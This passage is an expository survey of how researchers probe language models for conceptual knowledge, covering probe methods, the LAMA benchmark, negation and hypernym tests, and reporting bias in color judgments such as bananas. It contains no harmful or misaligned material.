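# Probing language models for concepts rather than facts

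## Facts, concepts and the ways of testing for them

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict words. In the process it learns a good deal about the world, and a line of research that took shape around 2019 tries to measure how much. This research uses probes, which are tests meant to reveal what a model knows or represents, through its answers or its internal states. Most probes test factual knowledge, which concerns relations between particular things, such as Dante and his birthplace. Fewer test conceptual knowledge, which concerns what belongs to a category, how categories nest within one another, and what is generally true of their members.

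A knowledge graph makes the difference visible. It is a set of statements, each linking two items by a named relation. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *COPEN*, drew one around Dolly, the sheep that scientists in Scotland cloned in 1996. A version of it reads:

- Dolly – born in – UK
- Dolly – instance of – sheep
- sheep – subclass of – mammal
- mammal – subclass of – animal
- mammal – has the property – feeds its young on milk

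The first line is a fact about how two entities, or particular things, are related. It is independent of the other lines, which would stay the same if Dolly had been born in France. The remaining lines together imply that Dolly is an animal and that sheep feed their young on milk, although neither statement is on the list.

English uses "is a" for both "instance of", which links an entity to a category, and "subclass of", which links a category to a more general one. Only "subclass of" is transitive. Sheep are mammals and mammals are animals, so sheep are animals. But although Dolly is a sheep and the sheep is a species, Dolly is not a species. Categories linked by "subclass of" form a taxonomy, and a single path up it, such as sheep, mammal, animal, is a concept chain. The word for a more general category is a hypernym, so "mammal" is a hypernym of "sheep". Each property belongs at some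 level of the chain, and the categories below that level inherit it. Producing milk belongs at "mammal", so it applies to sheep but not to animals in general.

Conceptual knowledge overlaps with commonsense, the everyday knowledge that most people share and therefore seldom write down, but neither contains the other. "Mammals feed their young on milk" and "bananas are yellow" are both statements about categories, but schoolbooks and encyclopedias often print the first, while people rarely write the second. Researchers call the gap between what texts mention and what is true reporting bias. Some conceptual knowledge is not widely shared. Few people could say offhand, for example, that the echidna is a mammal that lays eggs. Some commonsense is about events rather than categories, for instance that a glass pushed off a table will probably break. If a model that learns only from text fails on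 the color of bananas, the cause may be that its training texts rarely mention it, but this would not explain a failure on mammals and milk.

### What a language model computes

Before training, a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. During training, the network receives text with a word missing and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In GPT models, the missing word is always the next one. In BERT, the 2018 Google model used in much early probing, it can be anywhere in the sentence.

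Between the text and the prediction lie layers of computation. Each layer turns every word into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in the smaller standard version of BERT), and these vectors are the model's activations. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write the last step as

p(word | context) = softmax(W**h** + **b**)

where **h** is the final vector at the position in question, W a learned matrix with one row for each word in the vocabulary, **b** a learned offset for each word, and softmax a function that converts the resulting scores into probabilities summing to one.

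A language model has no entry reading "sheep – subclass of – mammal" that a researcher could look up. If the model has learned this relation, it is spread across the parameters, so probes have to detect it through the model's output probabilities or its activations.

### One item, three probes

Peng and colleagues used three methods to test the same models on statements such as "Mammals feed their young on milk", which a model should judge true.

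Zero-shot probing uses the model without further training. The researcher writes a template that turns the question into ordinary text, such as the statement followed by "true" in one version and "false" in the other. The model assigns each version a probability, and the more probable version counts as its answer.

A linear probe reads the activations instead. The researcher feeds the model a few thousand statements labeled true or false and records one activation vector **h** for each. A small classifier then learns a weight for every number in the vector, adds up the weighted numbers, and outputs "true" if the total exceeds a threshold. The model's weights do not change. The researcher judges the classifier by how well it does on statements that were not in its training data, including ours about milk.

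Fine-tuning uses the same labelled statements but trains all the model's parameters, 110 million in the smaller BERT. The fine-tuned model then classifies the milk statement.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Researchers usually read a zero-shot score as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a wrong answer may result from how the question is worded. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) found that BERT ranked Intel first when completing "DirectX is developed by ___", but correctly ranked Microsoft first for "___ released the DirectX". They raised BERT's accuracy on one large set of facts from 31.1 to 39.6 percent by finding better wordings and combining them, without changing the model.

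Besides the wording of the prompt, the choice of which words count toward the score can also change the result. Peng and colleagues tested BERT on picking, from 21 candidates, the entity most similar in kind to a given one. BERT scored between 7.5 and 20.3 percent depending on which part of the sentence they counted, and they reported the best setting.

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) provides more recent evidence for the lower-bound reading. It defines knowledge of a fact as the share of answer pairs, one right and one wrong, in which the right answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's word probabilities or from a linear classifier trained on its activations. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the classifier measured on average 40 percent more knowledge, in relative terms, than the best score based on probabilities, though the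 gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. For 9 percent of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts. All the questions were about entities (spouses, authors, manufacturers, record labels), so the study leaves open whether knowledge of categories is hidden to the same degree.

A test score can also overstate what a model knows, because models can guess correctly. Random guessing gets half of true-or-false items right on average. In the fact set that Jiang and colleagues used, more than half of the answers to "native language" are French, and a rule that always gives the most common answer for each relation scores 22.0 percent without using any information about individual subjects. For questions about categories, one-word blanks can instead understate what a model knows.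 "Dante was born in ___" has one right answer, but "birds have ___" has many, and *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that a test expecting "legs" may mark "eyes" as an error.

A score is no longer a lower bound on what a model knows once training is involved, even if only the prompt is trained. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, tuned prompts on a separate set of facts and got BERT to 48.6 percent. That score may overstate what BERT already knew, because a simple classifier that saw only the training facts, with no language model behind it, got 24.6 percent of the test facts right, by learning, for example, that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. Tuned prompts even drew some correct answers from networks with random parameters.

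A probe can infer answers from its training examples, and this problem is worse for categories than for facts about entities. A probe trained on the fact that goats and cows feed their young on milk can make a good guess about sheep. Facts about entities might seem safe from this problem, since Dante's birthplace doesn't help predict John Donne's.

The problem is greatest with fine-tuning, because a network with millions of free parameters will learn the task from the training items as well as draw on what it already knew. Peng and colleagues therefore treat the fine-tuned score as an upper bound, reasoning that if even the fine-tuned model fails, the knowledge was not there. This inference is reasonable but not certain. On a harder version of the property task, where a model must judge a property correctly at every level of a concept chain, four of their six models did worse after fine-tuning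 than with no task training. Their fine-tuned scores therefore fell below the supposed lower bound and cannot be upper bounds on what the models knew. Peng and colleagues trained on one set of categories and tested on another. In discussing similar reversals with linear probes, they suspect that training taught shallow regularities that did not carry over to the new categories.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

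Linear probes sit between the other two methods. The classifier is small, so it should be able to learn little on its own. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure how much it can learn. Their ordinary task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, another language model from 2018. For the control task, they randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags, which the word kept wherever it appeared. ELMo could not have learned these random tags from text, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised each word's tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

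| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, one wide hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Same network, much narrower hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. On the control task, the wide network memorises almost everything, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is little evidence of what ELMo encodes. The linear probe memorises less, but it still gets 71.2 percent of the random tags right, so using a linear probe does not by itself rule out memorisation.

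Suppose a probe is trained to detect mammals from sentences about sheep, goats and dogs. If the test uses new sentences about the same animals, the probe can pass by memorising three words. Memorising those words won't help if the test uses sentences about otters. This is a good reason to use different categories for training and testing, even if doing so causes problems elsewhere.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks hardly resemble language. Their random tags make "love" a noun everywhere or a verb everywhere, so the best way to solve the task is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where a control task gave a misleading result. A probe built from a prompt scored 74.48 percent on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

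Selectivity is therefore best treated as a warning sign. A survey of interpretability methods, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents it as the baseline for probe accuracy. The better recent work also designs the control around the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early in a chain of reasoning an activation occurred, so the control labels depended on position.

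Controls of this kind cannot show whether the model uses the information a probe finds in its activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats this as the main limitation of the method. Testing for use requires altering the activations and watching the model's behaviour, and the results he reviews are mixed. In one experiment, researchers used a probe to guide changes to the activations, and the model's subject-verb agreement improved. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read with high accuracy, and the model's word predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

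### Five signs of organised knowledge

One correct answer about sheep is weak evidence that a model has organised knowledge of them, since the sentence may have appeared in its training text. Organised knowledge should show in how the model's answers and activations relate to one another, and there are five signs to look for.

1. Members of a category group together. Dolly should come out closer to Grumpy Cat, a cat once famous on the internet, than to the UK, even though "Dolly" and "UK" have the higher co-occurrence, meaning that they appear near each other in text more often.

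2. Levels of generality stay apart. Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023), in *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, split this into two requirements. If sandals are shoes, then shoes are not sandals; and if shoes are in turn footwear, sandals are footwear too.

3. Properties pass down to members. This is property inheritance: if all footwear is manufactured, so are sandals. Many properties hold only in general, and a model that concludes from "birds can fly" that penguins can has applied the rule too widely.

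4. Answers agree across wordings and tasks. BERT's switch from Intel to Microsoft is a failure of this sort. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) pushes harder, by inserting a "not" or by putting a stray word in front of the question, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". A settled belief about birds should survive the stray word and respond to the "not".

5. Changing the category representation changes the answers. If a researcher alters whatever in the activations appears to stand for "mammal", the model's answers about sheep and milk should shift, while its answer about where Dolly was born should not.

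## LAMA: filling in blanks about facts and categories

The best-known test of what language models know is LAMA (Language Model Analysis), which Petroni and colleagues released in 2019. They wanted to find out whether a model could be used in place of a knowledge base, a store of facts that a program can query directly. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the missing word in a sentence stating that fact.

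Each fact starts as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For most relations, the researchers wrote a template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". They fill in the subject, leave the object blank and give the model "Dante was born in ___". The model assigns a probability to every word on a fixed list of about 21,000, and it gets the item right only if "Florence" has the highest probability. The probing is zero-shot, meaning the model gets no further training. The score on a relation is the percentage of items the model gets right.

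The list contains only words in the vocabularies of all six tested models, which makes the comparison fair. Every answer must therefore be a single word, so LAMA can include "Florence" as an answer but not "New York". If a subject has several known correct objects, as with the countries that Kenya has diplomatic relations with, the researchers remove all but the one being tested from the list before ranking, so that the others don't count against the model.

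The triples and questions come from four sources. Google-RE covers births and deaths of people in Wikipedia. T-REx is a sample from Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that accompanies Wikipedia. ConceptNet is a collection of commonsense statements, many of them from volunteers. For these, LAMA takes a sentence a volunteer wrote and blanks out the last item. SQuAD is a set of reading-comprehension questions, and Petroni and colleagues rewrote 305 of them as fill-in-the-blank sentences. The table compares BERT-large, the bigger of the two standard BERT models, with a rule that always gives the most common answer for each relation.

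| Source | A question of this kind | Items | Relations | Most common answer (%) | BERT-large (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Dante was born in ___ | 5,527 | 3 | 4.4 | 10.5 |
| T-REx | iPod Touch is produced by ___ | 34,039 | 41 | 22.0 | 32.3 |
| ConceptNet | Ravens can ___ | 11,458 | 16 | 4.8 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | The theory of relativity was developed by ___ | 305 | – | – | 17.4 |

These scores attracted attention, though they look low, because BERT had received no training for the task. On T-REx, a program built to extract facts from text scored 33.8 percent, even though the researchers gave it sentences that stated the facts and helped it match the names. BERT-large's T-REx scores also varied widely with the type of relation. It scored 74.5 percent where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with countries and capitals, and 24.3 percent where a subject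 can have many objects and an object many subjects.

LAMA therefore tested commonsense as well as facts. BERT-large scored 19.2 percent on ConceptNet, lower than on T-REx, but four times what guessing the most common answers would get. On T-REx, it scored only about one and a half times the equivalent baseline. LAMA also tested categories. The 41 relations in T-REx include "instance of" and "subclass of", which link Dolly to sheep and sheep to mammals. One item reads "English bulldog is a subclass of ___". BERT-large got no credit because the expected answer, "dog", was its third guess, after "dogs" and "breeds".

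### One triple at a time

LAMA tests each of these links separately. A program that only stored every LAMA sentence with its answer would score 100 percent. It would complete "Ravens can ___" with "fly" and "Birds have ___" with "feathers". But it could not answer whether ravens have feathers, even if another stored sentence stated that ravens are birds, because it would not connect the sentences into a taxonomy.

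Although BERT is not a lookup table, a correct answer from it can be weak evidence that it has the underlying concepts. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, by Kassner and Schütze, reports BERT-large's top completions for "A beagle is a type of ___": "dog", the right answer, with a probability of about 90 percent, then "animal" with about 2.5 percent and "pigeon" with about 1.7 percent. A model that had learned that beagles are dogs and dogs are animals ought to separate "animal" from "pigeon" more clearly, though a low probability for "animal" is not itself a fault, since the nearest category is the most natural completion and the probabilities have to sum to one.

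An average score also hides which related facts a model gets right together. Suppose one model correctly answers that beagles are dogs and dogs are animals, but misses that robins are birds and birds are animals. Another correctly answers that beagles are dogs and robins are birds, but misses that dogs and birds are animals. Both score 50 percent, but only the first gets both steps from beagle to animal right.

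The scoring can also miss conceptual knowledge that a model has. Petroni and colleagues noticed that BERT-large's wrong answers were mostly of the right type. For Joe Cocker's record label, it ranked EMI, BMG and Universal above the expected answer, Capitol. All three are record companies, so the model got the category right, but LAMA gives it zero because the ​specific company is wrong.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, found the same division when they put a solved example before the question, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before "Steve Jobs was born in ___". Examples raised the scores, nearly always because the model got the type of answer right more often. Among answers of the right type, the correct one rose or fell in rank more or less at random. This result is disappointing for a test of facts but mildly encouraging for a test of concepts,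 although the words "was born in" already imply a place, so a model can get the type right without knowing anything about the person.

### What a correct guess can rest on

Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT-large might be scoring well for the wrong reasons, since it could have learned which objects tend to occur with which subjects. Other researchers soon looked for the reasons behind its scores, starting with the wording of the prompts.

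Jiang and colleagues generated alternative wordings by taking the linking words from Wikipedia sentences that contained both halves of a known pair, and by translating existing templates into German and back. The best single wording per relation raised BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx from 32.3 to 39.4 percent, and a weighted combination of wordings raised it to 43.9 percent. Accuracy is 56.1 percent if a fact counts as known whenever any wording produces the right answer.

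One of the largest gains came from replacing "x is a subclass of y" with "x is a type of y", which added 22.7 points on the smaller BERT. People seldom write that a bulldog is a subclass of dog, so a good part of BERT's apparent lack of knowledge about categories came from the template's unnatural wording. Even a trivial edit, changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the question about footballers' positions, added 23.2 points.

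Cao and colleagues offered an alternative to the view that better wording uncovers knowledge the model already had. A few answers are very common in LAMA, so a wording that makes those answers likely will score well whatever the subject is. To test this, they built a second set of facts with the same 41 relations, in which every answer to a relation occurs equally often. With the original templates, BERT-large's precision fell from 30.4 percent on their version of LAMA to 16.5 percent on the new set.

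BERT's guesses barely changed on the new set. The five most common answers to a relation cover on average 7.8 percent of the items in this set, but BERT's five most common guesses still covered 52.2 percent. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, as in "___ was born in ___", and compared the model's guesses for the second blank with its guesses when the name was included. The two distributions had a correlation above 0.6 in more than half of the relations.

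Some of the wordings that had raised scores also had little to do with the relation. For the place where someone worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.3 percent and "x used to work in y" scored 11.0. For "instance of", "x is a small y" scored 52.6 percent and "x is a y" scored 30.2, although belonging to a category has nothing to do with being small. Cao and colleagues conclude that the higher-scoring prompts fit LAMA's mix of answers and do not retrieve facts any better.

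That conclusion goes a little too far. A rule that always gave the same answer would score 1.7 percent on the evened-out facts, so BERT-large, at 16.5 percent, must be using the subject to some extent. Jiang and colleagues had also anticipated the problem and reported a second score, which averages the accuracies for each distinct answer. Always giving the most common answer scores 2.2 percent on this measure. Their combined wordings raised BERT-large's second score from 25.7 to 30.7 percent, less than half the improvement on the ordinary score, which rose from 32.3 to 43.9 percent.

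Models can also guess some LAMA answers from the form of a name. Jiang and colleagues report that when Pörner and colleagues removed these facts, including about a fifth of the T-REx items, scores fell sharply on the rest. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) lists this among several objections to treating language models as knowledge bases, alongside prompt bias and inconsistency under paraphrase. The paper itself traces predictions back to statistical properties of the training data.

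Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, tried to measure directly which words a model relies on. For example, a sentence opens with Columbus's name and date of birth and ends "died ____ was an Italian explorer", where the missing date is 20 May 1506. "Columbus" and "died" determine the answer, "died" and "was" are nearest to the blank, and "Columbus" and "explorer" occur most often with that date. Li and colleagues hid each pair in turn and recorded how far the right answer fell in the model's ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1.

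For BERT-large, hiding the words nearest the blank lowered the score by 0.41 on average, hiding the words that often appear with the answer lowered it by 0.18, and hiding the words that determine the fact lowered it by 0.16. Hiding random words lowered it by 0.10. Neighboring words matter partly because they carry the grammar of the blank, so the 0.41 drop is weaker evidence against the model than it looks. The small difference between 0.16 and 0.10 is stronger evidence. On the facts where the model did rely on the determining words, it also performed better and more consistently when the questions were reworded.

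### "Not" and the stray word

If a model fills a blank by association, the word "not" should make little difference, because "A beagle is not a type of ___" prompts the same associations as the version without "not". Kassner and Schütze negated 42,867 LAMA sentences. BERT-large still completed the negated beagle sentence with "dog", with a probability of about 82 percent.

In most groups of relations, the model's rankings of the vocabulary with and without "not" had a correlation above 0.85. Its first guess was less stable. BERT-large gave the same first word for both versions of 31 percent of the ConceptNet items, and of no more than 54 percent of the items in any group. So the model doesn't completely ignore "not", but a new first guess doesn't always show understanding. For "Isaac's chains are made out of ___", BERT-large chose silver, and for the negated version it chose iron, which had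 been its third choice. In most groups, changing the subject, for example from Einstein to Newton, affected the ranking more than adding "not" did, even though "not" should rule out the answer that was correct before.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that negated sentences are too rare in ordinary text, so they trained a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with as many negative sentences as positive ones. The language had 200 subjects in ten groups of 20, and the members of a group shared their properties. For example, every member of one group "is good" and "is not bad". For some subjects, the researchers held back either the positive or the negative sentences, which the model could have inferred from the opposite adjective or from the rest of the group. It reproduced about 90 percent of the sentences it had seen and got about 20 percent of the missing ones right. After fine-tuning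 on sentences marked true or false, the same network classified every unseen sentence correctly. BERT could evidently represent the pattern, but predicting missing words had not led it to do so. This bears on categories as much as on negation, since the model failed to carry a group's property over to one of its members.

In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze took questions that BERT-large had answered correctly and put a misleading word in front. On the ConceptNet questions, a randomly chosen word made the model miss 52 percent. A word that the model had already ranked fairly high as an answer, which was a deliberately harder test, made it miss 83 percent. There were only 146 ConceptNet questions. Still, a person who knows what a beagle is would not be misled by "Pigeon? A beagle is a type of ___". BERT-large still ranked "dog" first, but with a probability of only 27 percent, against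 25 percent for "pigeon".

### Asking for the category

The same format can test knowledge of categories if the prompts ask only for hypernyms. Allyson Ettinger did this first, in 2020, with prompts such as "A robin is a ___". According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), BERT's first guess was the expected hypernym about 40 percent of the time, and the expected word was always among its first five guesses. But she used only 18 nouns.

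Ravichander, Hovy and colleagues extended the list to 576 prompts in *On the Systematicity of Probing Contextualized Word Representations* (2020). They kept Ettinger's nine categories (bird, insect, fish, vehicle, tool, building, tree, flower and vegetable) and added single-sense nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. On the longer list, BERT's first guess was the expected word 23 percent of the time, and its first five guesses included it 49 percent of the time.

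In a sample of 50 misses, BERT gave a different but valid hypernym in 14 percent, something too general to be useful in 30 percent, as in "An imaret is a noun", and the word itself in 10 percent, as in "A yacht is a yacht". Many of the misses were therefore not really errors about categories. In another 12 percent, BERT was misled by part of the word, as in "A penknife is a pen". This mistake is easy to make because part of an English word can name its category, as "boat" does in "steamboat".

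To get around this, Ravichander and colleagues also had BERT choose among only the nine category words. They then asked the same question in the plural. Anyone who knows that a robin is a bird knows that robins are birds, so a model that answers one question correctly should also answer the other correctly. They compared BERT with two simpler methods. The first gave BERT the noun followed directly by the blank, without "is a" or "are". The second used word2vec, a 2013 method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to surround it, and picked the category word whose vector was closest to the noun's.

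| Percentage correct, nine options | BERT, full sentence | BERT, noun and blank only | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 67.5 | 30.6 | 60.6 |
| Plural | 44.1 | 39.8 | 54.7 |
| Both | 36.6 | 20.7 | 43.8 |

Always choosing the most common category would score 22.9 percent. BERT did much better than that with singular nouns, but when the nouns it had classified correctly were made plural, it got only 54 percent of them right. The failures include everyday words. BERT's top choice for "A car is a ___" was "vehicle", but for "cars are ___" it was "trees".

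The plural question is a less natural way to ask for a category. "Robins are ___" leads as easily to "small" or "common" as to "birds". Adjectives weren't among the nine options, but when a sentence doesn't call for a category, BERT may simply choose the words it generally prefers. In the plural, the full sentence did only 4 points better than the noun and blank alone, which suggests that "are" gave BERT very little information about what kind of word should fill the blank. So the plural score, like any zero-shot score, may understate what BERT had learned. Still, BERT's answers did not agree across wordings, and such agreement is one sign of organised knowledge.

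The word2vec results are a bigger problem for the test itself. Word2vec beats BERT on the paired questions and picks the right category for 61 percent of the nouns in the singular. Yet closeness between vectors cannot represent which of two words is more general, because "robin" is exactly as close to "bird" as "bird" is to "robin". Choosing among nine well-separated categories therefore shows that a model groups similar things together, but very little about hierarchy.

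Ravichander and colleagues suspected that BERT was largely recalling sentences. BERT chose correctly 78 percent of the time when Wikipedia contained the exact wording, such as "a robin is a bird", compared with 67.5 percent overall. The nouns it got right were also somewhat more frequent. This is fair evidence that exposure helps, but the difference in accuracy is too small to establish that BERT only recalls, especially since pairs that appear together in a plain definition are likely to be easier for other reasons.

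They also trained a small network to judge, from BERT's vectors for two words, whether one was a hypernym of the other. Half the pairs were genuine, so guessing would score 50 percent. When the specific words were new but the hypernyms had appeared in training, the network scored 92.8 percent. When the hypernyms were new too, it scored 58.5 percent, about the same as a network trained on word2vec-style vectors. It had learned to recognize members of particular categories, but little about the relation "is a kind of" that applied to other categories. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) credits this experiment with establishing the basic method for studying such relations, and warns, based on its results, that a trained probe's score can easily be inflated.

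Hanna and Mareček (2021), in *Analyzing BERT's Knowledge of Hypernymy via Prompting*, went back to prompting BERT with plain sentences and varied the wording. Their prompts included "A(n) x is a ___", "A(n) x is a type of ___" and a pattern built around "my favourite". According to *RaTE* (2023), which uses some of these patterns to check automatically built taxonomies, "is a" beat "is a type of" on one of their word lists, and the "my favourite" pattern also did well. Jiang and colleagues had found "is a type of" far better than "is a subclass of", but it is evidently not always the best wording.

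Hanna and Mareček report an accuracy of up to 57 percent for BERT, while *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* reports 48 percent for its best setting. The two papers probably used different word lists or scoring methods, but both figures are well above the 23 percent that Ravichander and colleagues got with an open vocabulary. Hanna and Mareček also found that prompting BERT could beat other methods of finding hypernyms without labeled examples, even when BERT was free to answer with any word. However, *RaTE* points out that a free choice of words also lets in common phrases that have nothing to do with categories, such as "seafood is a kind of disappointment", so it pools the answers to five groups of patterns instead of relying on a single one.

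### After BERT

Nearly all of these numbers are for BERT, a 2018 model with at most 340 million parameters, so they are mainly of historical interest. Larger models soon did better at the same kind of task. *Why Do Neural Language Models Still Need Commonsense Knowledge* (Kwon, Kang and colleagues, 2022) turned ConceptNet triples covering 32 relations into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured what share of the listed answers appeared among a model's first hundred guesses. For the largest BERT-type models, the share was around 40 percent. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did clearly better than GPT-1 and GPT-2.

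A hundred guesses is generous, since ConceptNet lists fewer than five answers per question on average. Models found over 60 percent of the answers about what things are made of, but under 20 percent of those about where things are found. The BERT-type models also had trouble telling opposite relations apart. To fill in "children and ___ are opposite" correctly, a model has to rank "adults" above "kids", although both words often appear with "children". Kwon and colleagues found that what these models had learned depended heavily on how predictable one word of a pair was from the other, which fits the earlier evidence about association.

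LAMA did not suit the models that followed. *BEAR* (2024) identifies two obstacles: LAMA allows only answers that are a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and it relies on blanks in the middle of a sentence, which BERT was trained to fill and GPT-style models were not. *BEAR* proposes a replacement that works for both kinds of model. Most current tests ask a model questions directly, with either open-ended or multiple-choice answers.

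The gap between what a model has learned and what it answers also appears outside fill-in-the-blank tests. Gekhman and colleagues found it in 2025 with open questions, in models more than twenty times the size of BERT-large. Multiple-choice tests have a related weakness. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reworded only the wrong options in two standard tests, which should not affect a model that has learned the answer. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, accuracy fell by about 12 to 13 percent for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, it fell by 6 to 10 percent.

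The paper reports the same sensitivity in frontier models, with gaps it describes as rather small but clearly visible at every scale. Larger models are therefore less sensitive to wording, but still sensitive to it. Neither test covers links in a taxonomy, so the result doesn't show whether a current model would still sort "car" and "cars" into different categories. It is still a reason to keep posing questions in more than one form, as Ravichander and colleagues did.

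## Tests of the commonsense that texts leave unsaid

Better wording can only bring out what a model has picked up from its training text, and reporting bias keeps much of commonsense out of that text. Gordon and Van Durme named this bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013). The paper discusses programs that collect general knowledge by counting statements, on the assumption that whatever people write often is probably typical. Its counts from about a trillion words of web text show that this assumption is unsafe.

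| More usual in life | Mentions | Less usual in life | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| breathed | 725,034 | murdered | 2,843,529 |
| was on time | 23,997 | was late | 368,922 |
| motorcycle crash | 269,158 | plane crash | 603,933 |

The United States had about 101,000 motorcycle crashes in 2006 and 83 plane crashes, but the web text doesn't reflect that difference accurately. It also distorts how common properties are. It mentions people's eyes about 390 times as often as their spleens, although nearly everyone has both.

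Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to two habits: speakers leave out what the listener already knows, and they talk about what interests people. The philosopher Paul Grice had described the first as a rule of conversation. The two habits can conflict. A scratch on the left bicep is unusual, but people rarely mention one because it doesn't matter. Brown hair is ordinary, yet texts mention it more often than red hair, though by a much smaller margin than the number of people with each would suggest. The bias also varies with the kind of text, so no single correction would undo it.

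Some unstated knowledge leaves traces in text. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" that dropped glasses often break. A program that counts explicit statements misses such traces, but a language model might pick them up because it learns from whole sentences.

### Green bananas

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the comparison with BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model with BERT's design but much more training text. They used published statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things in a lifetime, then compared these estimates with the models' scores for completions of sentences such as "The person is ___". On a measure of mismatch where zero is a perfect fit, raw text counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both 3.77. The models did better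 than the counts on blinking and eating but overestimated how often rare events happen, especially dying, and BERT's most likely completion of "The person is ___" was "killed".

This is a harsh test because the sentence isn't a question about what people usually do. A model that has learned English well should give "The person is breathing" a low probability, because people rarely write it. Questions about the typical color of an object are fairer because they are directly about what is normal.

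The correct answers for these tests still have to come from a source other than text. Shwartz and Choi hid the color words in Wikipedia sentences and had the models restore them. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million of these sentences raised BERT-large's score from 56.4 to 70.1 percent. But green is the most common color for a banana in those sentences, and after fine-tuning, both BERT-large and RoBERTa-large ranked green first in "The ___ banana is tasty". Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that their answer key is itself biased towards the unusual.

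Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, got their answers from people instead. Online workers rated, from 1 to 5, how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors, and the researchers converted the ratings into proportions. A carrot came out about 80 percent orange. They then computed the same proportions from text:

P(color | object) = count("color object") / total count of the object with any of the 11 colors

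In Google's collection of digitized books, "green banana" appears 332 percent more often than "yellow banana", or 432 times for every 100. If those were the only two colors, bananas would be 81 percent green by the formula (432 out of 532).

Texts should leave out color most often for objects with one typical color, because readers can fill it in themselves. In the same books, 5.6 percent of mentions of such objects included a color, compared with 20.3 percent for objects that can be any color, such as shirts and cars. The color mentioned most often with an object in the books was correct for 43.9 percent of the 198 single-color objects. RoBERTa and GPT-2 did no better than this count, scoring 42.9 and 40.4 percent, even though Paik and colleagues used the best of several wordings for each object.

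A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, ran the test on much larger models, GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They worded every prompt the same way ("It is known that most bananas have the color ___"), sometimes putting five solved examples first.

| Single-color objects | Parameters | No examples (% right) | Five examples (% right) |
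|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 | 350 million | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| Largest GPT-3 | 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| Smallest PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| Largest PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

Size made a large difference within each family, where the models are most alike in other respects. The larger models also moved away from the text counts. With five examples, the correlation between GPT-3's color rankings and people's across all 521 objects rose from 0.25 in the smallest version to 0.62 in the largest. The correlation between GPT-3's rankings and the book counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57, then fell to 0.56. Apparently, small models haven't yet learned even the misleading pattern, larger ones learn it, and the largest overcome it.

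How large models overcome it is unclear. Liu and colleagues counted only phrases of two or three words, so a large model may have learned the right color from longer passages that their counts missed. It may also have learned that "most" signals the typical case, which "green banana" on its own does not. Both would be learning from text, but the first is closer to recall than to working out something nobody wrote. Picking "red" from a list of 11 words also doesn't show that a model represents scarlet as a shade of red.

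### From clues to concepts and back

Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, tested many kinds of properties at once, not just color. They use "tacit assumption" in the linguist Ellen Prince's sense, to mean something people take for granted about a kind of thing, such as that bears have claws. They took their material from a psychological study in which people listed the properties of 638 everyday concepts.

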